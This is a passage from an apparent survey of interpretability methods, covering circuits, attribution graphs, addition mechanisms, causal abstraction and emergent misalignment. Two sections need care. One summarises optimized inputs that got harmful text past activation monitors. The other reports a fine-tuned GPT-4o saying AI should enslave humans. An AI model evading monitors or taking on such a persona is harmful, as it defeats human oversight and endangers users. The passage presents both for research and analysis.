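Wang and colleagues used sentences built from 15 templates, such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. The circuit explains this lead, which is a narrower behaviour than giving the right answer. The right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, presumably because it counts other words as errors too.

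The units are attention heads, each considered at a particular position in the sentence. To find the connections, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, but only along one route, for instance straight to the final scores. They started at the answer and worked backwards:

1. Three *name movers* in late layers act directly on the scores. From the last position they mostly attend to "Anna", and they copy what they attend to. In a test with 1,000 samples, the name that such a head received was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
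2. Four *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for subject) in earlier layers control where the name movers attend. They attend to the second "Tom" and make the name movers attend less to the first one.
3. Two *duplicate-token heads* attend from the second "Tom" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Two induction heads provide the same signal by another route. Earlier heads copy information about "Tom" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads find it there.

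The signal from the third group to the second mostly encodes a position and carries very little information about the name itself. Patching in signals for a different position reduced the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in different names at the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching those heads.

These parts are enough for a rough derivation. Let $a_A$ and $a_T$ be the attention that a name mover gives to "Anna" and "Tom", and let $c$ be how strongly it raises the score of a name it copies. Its contribution to Anna's lead is then about

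$$c\,(a_A-a_T)$$

With $c=4$ and attention of 0.3 on each name, the head contributes nothing. If the S-inhibition heads shift the attention to 0.6 and 0.1, the head contributes 2. The derivation doesn't depend on which names are in the sentence, so it also covers untested sentences.

It also predicts that the model will fail if "Anna" occurs twice as well, because the duplicate signal should then no longer separate the two names. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Anna had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the insertion. When the inserted sentence repeated "Tom", the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the result still supports the derivation.

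The account is incomplete. It barely covers the layers of neurons, although the model fails at the task without the ones after the first layer. Two further heads consistently push against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only guess that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. The circuit also failed their hardest completeness test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model differ most in behaviour. They found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the lead.

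The connections between components matter as much as their labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, which names the main types of heads but gets a connection wrong by having the S-inhibition heads lower Tom's score directly. Someone who believed this would look for their effect in the wrong place. The example also shows that famous circuits can be poor tests, because an AI system asked to rediscover this one may recall it from training instead.

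### Attribution graphs

Whole heads are manageable units, but single neurons are harder to use because so many of them respond to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, therefore replace the neurons with learned features. Their tool is the *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the input of a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

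$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

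Replacing the neurons with the features gives a *replacement model*. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections for each prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

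The corrections also make the features interact linearly. If $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$, the total input to $t$ is

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. An *attribution graph* shows all such contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers *prune* the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

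In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) validated their graph of the Dallas example by changing features in the original model. The graph showed the two-step route through Texas alongside a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because the swap changed the answer as we would expect if the model used that step.

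The evidence for graphs in general is more mixed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. A long chain in a graph therefore deserves less credit than a single link. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the intervention procedure blocks indirect effects within a range of layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important test.

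They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they tried, but it helps correct the impression from successful case studies that the method usually works.

Attention accounts for many of the failures. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the matching word "Aunt" that caused the model to attend there. For the same reason, it would miss the crucial step of the indirect-object circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads change where other heads attend. In another case, a model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, and the researchers could not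 trace why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the suppression of a feature explains the answer.

An outside replication had partial success. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year by using certain neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports features that favour larger numbers, but also some less tidy ones. One of the most influential features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another affected the scores only when the starting year was 11.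 Another feature favoured even years after odd ones and also responded to pairs of opposites such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain some of these irregularities. The result supports using the method to generate hypotheses, but two decompositions of the same model can give noticeably different parts.

Later work has made the graphs easier to produce. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that can also be used through a website, and Anthropic released graphs it had not yet analysed so that others could study them. But interpreting a graph is still slow. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from it, and validation can take longer.

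### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a good test for bottom-up explanation because researchers can run a model on every pair of small numbers and see which pairs activate each part. Three groups have done this and described the results very differently.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They patched attention heads and layers on short problems such as "226 – 68 =" to find a circuit. In the smaller Llama model, a few heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where layers of neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for high faithfulness.

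Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a given number. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule raises the right answer's score a little and the rules together usually give it the highest score.

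To test this, they ablated all the neurons that follow one type of rule. Accuracy on the problems the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it did on other problems. Ablating neurons from several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. Problems the model got wrong had no fewer applicable rules than those it got right, but the neurons involved gave the correct number slightly less support in total.

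The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rules themselves. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between the rule and the neuron's activity exceeded 0.6, so a match can be quite loose.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activations for a number $a$ fit a combination of a straight line and four circles:

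$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]\quad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a *helix*. As $a$ increases, its representation goes round each circle once every $T$ steps while also moving along the line. They argue that the models add by turning these circles like the hands of a clock, as small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circle with $T=10$ makes 6 tenths of a turn and then 9 tenths, ending at 5 tenths, so the answer ends in 5. The circle with $T=100$ reaches 95 hundredths. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle but 36 degrees apart on the $T=10$ circle, which therefore helps to distinguish 95 from 94. The line is also needed, because 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles.

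The main test was activation patching. In GPT-J, replacing one number's activations with those for another number raised the new answer's score by up to 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions (the leading principal components) and 3.09 for a polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark then assigned roles to the layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, which is the central step of the derivation, and this leaves a serious gap in the case for a clock algorithm. The evidence that the models use the helix to represent numbers is much stronger.

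The third account comes from the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found two main sets of features working in parallel. One set uses approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other handles last digits, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the approximate path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 fits the account less neatly, because the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

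Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 + 9 outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, it was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to predict the year. The correct year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature therefore deserves credit for explaining more than the model's answers to arithmetic exercises. The model's own description of its method deserves very little credit, because when asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one rather than the mechanism the researchers found.

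### Do the accounts compete?

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Suppose a neuron's input depends on the sum $t=a+b$ as

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(t-5)}{10}$$

The neuron's input is 1 if the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it responds only to sums that end in 5. Three descriptions of this activity could all be correct. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads the helix for the sum, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, and in an attribution graph, a feature with the same activity would belong to the last-digit path.

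Ameisen and colleagues compare the accounts in roughly this way. They find that their features broadly match the bag of heuristics, and they describe the approximate and last-digit paths as low- and high-precision versions of the clock. Their work also suggests how the models might carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. A feature that adds up separate inputs from $a$ and $b$ and then applies a threshold cannot respond to every pair with a given sum and to no others. Let $f(a,b)$ be its input before the threshold. Then

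$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

Suppose the threshold is zero. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active on a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate step, which can come from features such as the one for 6 + 9, each covering a small group of pairs.

The two accounts still disagree, because a clock treats all sums alike, whereas a bag of heuristics can have gaps and exceptions. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. Several results favour a mixture. Kantamneni and Tegmark's wave formulas for the important neurons preserved about 75% of the real values' performance. Some important features in the graphs, such as one for sums beginning with 9, do not fit the waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark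 accept that the clock may be one method among several. One could test this by rotating only the $T=10$ circle by a tenth of a turn on all 10,000 sums. The last digit should go up by one for nearly every sum if the model relies mainly on the clock, but only for some sums if it relies mainly on local rules.

For now, the helix deserves credit for explaining how these models represent the numbers they add, and the neurons and features for explaining individual steps. No single algorithm yet deserves credit for explaining addition in language models. Some models split numbers into separate digits, and both research groups expect that this could require a different method.

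### A web agent that invents page elements

These successes involve short prompts with one-word answers. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the same kinds of tools on a web agent, a language model that carries out tasks on live websites. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. At each step it received a list of the actions available on the page, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked "Shop".

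Some methods worked well without explaining much. A linear probe predicted these mistakes before the model wrote anything, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the mistakes and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list, the probes did much worse and steering lost much of its effect. The direction seems to have combined the tendency to invent elements with details of the format.

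Attempts to find a circuit did worse. The best combination of heads and layers corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. Strengthening a single layer of neurons could make the model produce an invalid action, but the result was often gibberish, unlike the plausible search boxes the model normally invented. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, since the probability of the invented word "Search" fell to 0.33 when the researchers scrambled the list, compared with 0.67 when they scrambled the task description. They could not tell which property of the list was responsible. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history when the list was scrambled.

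A fair comparison was also hard to find. In the indirect-object task, a researcher can change one name and leave the rest of the sentence alone. With the agent, removing the chosen action from its list led to an invented action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after a single step.

This is one failure in one fairly small model. The low 8.9% might also reflect the choice of units. Whole heads and layers may be too coarse, and the pretrained sparse autoencoder that Aghzal and colleagues tried had learned from ordinary text rather than from agents carrying out tasks. But they had no better units available, so the result fairly reflects what the bottom-up approach could offer for this problem.

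### The objection to the causal-mechanistic paradigm

Some critics think the difficulty is more fundamental than the limits of the tools. They object to what they call the *causal-mechanistic paradigm*, the belief that researchers can divide an AI system into smaller causal parts and use them to explain its behaviour precisely. They argue that a network can produce the same behaviour in many internal ways, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. A familiar example is a cash register and a child following the same algorithm. A careful account of one way may therefore miss the others, including those that matter for safety.

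The critics rely on two kinds of evidence. One is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component. The other comes from Bailey and colleagues (2024), who attacked monitors designed to detect harmful behaviour from a model's activations. They optimized inputs so that the model would still produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. The attacks produced harmful text more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. They then retrained a monitor on each new attack more than 70 times, and each time the next attack got past it.

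One reply is that each of the many possible mechanisms is still a mechanism. When the model produces harmful text under attack, some of its activations cause that text, and a researcher can study them. Bailey and colleagues defeated monitors, which mostly rely on correlations between activations and harm. A correlation that holds for ordinary inputs can fail for inputs designed to break it. Self-repair is also less mysterious than the objection implies, since Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small by ablating the name movers and then looking for the heads that took over. This suggests that an explanation can sometimes include the alternatives.

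Another reply, from Lindsey and colleagues, is that training can produce mechanisms nobody would have thought to look for, and that studying the parts with few assumptions is a way to find them. Their best example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line.

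These replies defend explanations of particular behaviours. They are much weaker when the fact to be explained is that a model will never do something, because researchers would then have to rule out every mechanism that could produce the behaviour, including ones that appear only on unusual inputs or after many steps of an agent's work. Lindsey and colleagues largely concede this. They say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence of its safety, since there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

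## Top-down explanation: from behaviour to internal structure

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher working from the top down suspects that it works out $a+b$ first and then adds $c$. To earn explanatory credit for this idea, the researcher has to supply four things:

1. a hypothesis precise enough to predict the output when an intermediate value, such as $a+b$, changes;
2. a map from that value to particular activations in the network;
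3. experiments that change those activations and produce the predicted output;
4. at least one rival hypothesis that fails the same experiments.

Researchers can easily neglect the fourth. A hypothesis may pass because it is right, because the test was too easy, or because the map was flexible enough to let almost any hypothesis pass.

### Concepts as directions

*Representation Engineering*, which popularized the top-down label, took its outlook from cognitive neuroscience. It adopts the population-level view, in which the basic unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons and what any single neuron does matters little. The alternative is the neuron-level view, which explains a mind by its nodes and the connections between them.

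To find a direction for honesty, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector at some layer, each pair gives a difference

$$d_i=h(x_i^{\text{honest}})-h(x_i^{\text{dishonest}})$$

The direction $v$ can be the average of these differences or the main axis along which they vary. With differences of $(2.0, 0.1)$, $(1.8, -0.2)$ and $(2.2, 0.1)$, the average is $(2, 0)$, so $v$ points along the first coordinate. The score $v\cdot h(x)$ measures honesty on new inputs. Steering along $v$ should make the answers more honest, removing $v$ should weaken this behaviour, and putting $v$ back should restore it.

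This meets the third requirement reasonably well, but the hypothesis lacks detail. It holds that the model represents honesty and that this representation affects its answers, but it doesn't explain how the model computes or uses the representation. The direction might instead represent playing a part, since the prompts differ in what they instruct the model to do. A good test would be whether the direction also detects falsehoods that the model produces without any such instruction. Until then, the direction deserves more credit for making the behaviour controllable than for explaining it.

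### An interchange intervention on a sum

*Causal abstraction* demands a complete algorithm instead of a concept. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the three-number sum to introduce it. The algorithm computes $S=a+b$ and then outputs $S+c$. The hypothesis is that the activations at some location $L$ in the network play the part of $S$. An *interchange intervention* tests this by activation patching, with the algorithm supplying the prediction:

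1. Run the network on a *base* input, $(1,2,3)$. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a *source* input, $(4,5,6)$, and store the activations at $L$.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite $L$ with the stored activations.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. $S$ becomes $4+5=9$, so the output should be $9+3=12$.

If the network and the algorithm agree for every base and every source, $L$ has the same causal role as $S$, which a probe alone could not establish.

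With these numbers, however, an output of 12 would be weak evidence. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so swapping in any two of them adds 6. A different source can distinguish between the hypotheses.

| What $L$ holds | Output with source $(4,5,6)$ | Output with source $(7,5,4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 10 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 16 |

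*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison in a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, it tests whether the model has added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

Even if the researcher tries every pair of inputs, one other explanation is still possible. $L$ might store $a$ and $b$ separately, and the network might add them later. Replacing both numbers would then give the same output as replacing their sum. To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher has to look for a part of $L$ that carries only $a$. If replacing that part with its value from $(7,5,4)$ gives $7+2+3=12$ instead of 15, the network has not yet added the numbers at $L$.

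### Distributed alignment search

The sum example assumes that a variable has its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what happens when it doesn't. Their example is a small network that computes AND for two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons are

$$h_1=p\cos 20^\circ-q\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=p\sin 20^\circ+q\cos 20^\circ$$

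and it answers "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ holds $p$. The base input $(0,1)$ gives hidden values of $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and the source $(1,1)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. Copying $h_1$ from the source should make the answer "true", but $0.60+0.94$ is only 1.54, so the test fails. If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are $p$ and $q$ themselves. Swapping the first coordinate then turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$, and the answer is "true". The guess about the algorithm was right, but the map was wrong.

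*Distributed alignment search* learns the rotation. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions $k$ to give each variable. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activation vectors, copies $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back:

$$h'=R^{-1}\big[P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}+(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $P$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The network finishes its calculation from $h'$. Gradient descent then adjusts only $R$ to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in the XOR experiments. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn the number of dimensions as well.

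The main experiment used a task from developmental psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. The best map to sets of whole neurons reached 0.73. A rival algorithm, whose only intermediate value is the identity of the first object, stayed near the chance level of 0.50. These results come close to meeting the four requirements.

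Geiger and colleagues then checked whether the network had computed the relation or merely stored the objects for later. They trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside the supposed "these two match" variable. It scored only 0.51, which suggests that the network had computed the relation.

The same check gave the opposite result in BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". A variable for whether one word implies the other scored 1.00 in layer 9. But the second rotation split it into representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. A rival hypothesis, that the layer represents only the first sentence's word, had also scored 0.96. The layer therefore deserves credit for representing the words but not for comparing them, which may happen later.

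### When the map does the work

A rotation is a fairly restricted kind of map, and models may not store everything in straight directions, which is a reason to allow curved maps too. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map only has to be reversible, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

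In the sum example, suppose the network computes $b+c$ first. Its activations still differ for every input, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from them and assign the label $a+b$. When the experimenter swaps in a new label, the map can send the result to any activation vector that leads to the required total. The map itself contains the arithmetic, so every test succeeds.

The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, and on the matching-pairs task they got over 80% accuracy from a small network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, using the order of the names as the algorithm's variable. Only the two largest models learned the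 task, yet the flexible map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

The largest model started to do the task at around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Rotations, which are simpler maps, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. So only the rotations' scores depended on what the model had learned. Even so, Sutter and colleagues decline to conclude that models store the variable linearly, because they have no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

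The proof covers any algorithm, but the maps learned in practice did not always succeed. On the matching-pairs task, the rival algorithm based on the first object stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. The learned map for the language models also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training.

This failure is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's (2025) reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and even its odd consequence, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that such a claim can be true without being a good explanation, since we usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried. Suppose a child solves the matching task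 with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map built like a lookup table gives us no reason to expect this.

They add that a map is more likely to predict new behaviour if it uses representations the system relies on, which is one reason to prefer linear maps. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right. This answers the theorem well, but it changes the standard for explanation. A high score on familiar inputs shows that the researcher can control the network, but the algorithm gets credit as an explanation only when the map, fixed in advance, also works on new kinds of input.

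### Linear maps can borrow an effect

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. The base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If the model has a carry variable, swapping in the source's value should change 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible map, which applies an extra linear step to two of the rotated coordinates, found one with high accuracy.

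A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Let $u$ be a direction that is 1 for sums with a carry and 0 for others, and let $w$ be an unrelated direction that raises or lowers the answer. A linear map can describe the same activations with the coordinates

$$z_1=u,\qquad z_2=w-ku$$

If the experimenter swaps $z_1$ and keeps $z_2$ fixed, $w$ has to change as well:

$$w'=w_{\text{base}}+k\,(u_{\text{source}}-u_{\text{base}})$$

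With a suitable $k$, removing the carry lowers the answer by exactly 10, and swapping between two sums that both have a carry changes nothing. The algorithm predicts both results, even though $u$ may never affect $w$ when the model runs normally. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It resembles the subspace patching illusion, but the direction that changes the output need not be dormant, since the model may use it all the time for something else.

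They deliberately produced an absurd case in Pythia-1B, where a similar map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one. For the carry variable, they removed the two dimensions the map had found and tested the model on addition. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Self-repair could hide some damage, so this doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions, but it makes it unlikely that they are the model's main way of carrying.

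These maps also did well on held-out test data, so success on fresh examples of the same kind is not enough to confirm an explanation. A better test is to see whether the method also supports a rival explanation that nobody believes. Sutter and colleagues found that they could also link the carry direction to changes in the answer other than 10. If a method can make a carry add 7 as well as 10, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model does ordinary addition. As they point out, the model may still have a carry variable in some nonlinear form.

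### Emergent misalignment and personas

Researchers often want to explain behaviour that has no agreed algorithm. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

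In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the broad bad behaviour did not appear. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so learning to write bad code cannot fully explain the behaviour, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

This suggests a top-down hypothesis: fine-tuning makes the model act more like a malicious character, and the character affects all its answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a variable in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary text, one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers,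 and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. Its activity also helped identify which fine-tuned models were misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

The feature explains the breadth of the effect quite well. If many kinds of answers depend on one variable, training that raises the variable for code will also change answers about politics and personal problems. It does not explain why training raises this variable when the model could have learned the narrower rule of writing insecure code. The steering result also does not show that the feature is the only cause, because steering along a direction can make a model behave badly even if that direction doesn't account for most of the effect of fine-tuning. The name "persona" comes from people reading the texts that activate the feature.

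*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first gap. Training models to give bad advice in only one area required an extra penalty for changing their behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training data more efficiently and was more robust to small disturbances. This gives a reason for the breadth that doesn't depend on calling the variable a character.

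Researchers at Anthropic proposed a wider account the same year, the *persona selection model*. On this view, a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A training example then works like evidence about who is speaking:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{example})\propto P(\text{example}\mid\text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

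Suppose a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to slip a security flaw into someone's code. Each such example raises the odds of the malicious character tenfold. If a teacher has asked for the flaw, both characters might well supply it, so the odds barely change. The account therefore covers both the main result and the security-class control, and it connects emergent misalignment to how models take on roles in general.

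Almost any change in behaviour could also be attributed to a new character after the fact, just as an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm. The character account earns more credit when researchers specify the character first, predict how it would behave in situations absent from the fine-tuning data, and compare that prediction with a rival explanation's, such as a general tendency to give wrong answers. The account describes what training selects, so researchers still need work like Wang's to establish how the selection happens inside the network.

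### Explaining from behaviour alone

Some top-down explanations don't draw on the model's internals at all. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, distinguish *prompt engineering*, the search for wording that gets good results, from *prompt science*, which varies prompts systematically to test a claim about the model. They argue that a prompt is also an intervention, but on the input instead of an activation. They also say that interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected, although the finding that Claude plans its rhymes in advance is a clear exception.

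Tests of whether models can keep track of other people's beliefs show how changing a prompt can help decide between explanations of a model's behaviour. In one classic puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has to guess what is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model often still answered as if the person were mistaken. It may have been matching a familiar puzzle without representing beliefs at all, or it may have failed to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. When Pi and colleagues spelled out what the person could see, many of the errors disappeared, which favours the second explanation for those errors. These experiments did not need access to the model's activations, but they could not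 establish how the model represents beliefs, if it does.

A model's training objective can also explain its behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task, the input and the answer are common in text. One of their tasks was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Holtzman and Tan note that GPT-4 also did much better with the shifts people commonly use online (1, 3 and 13) than with others. A shift of 12 is no harder to compute than a shift of 13, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the difference.

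We can write the expected effect as

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher})\propto P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

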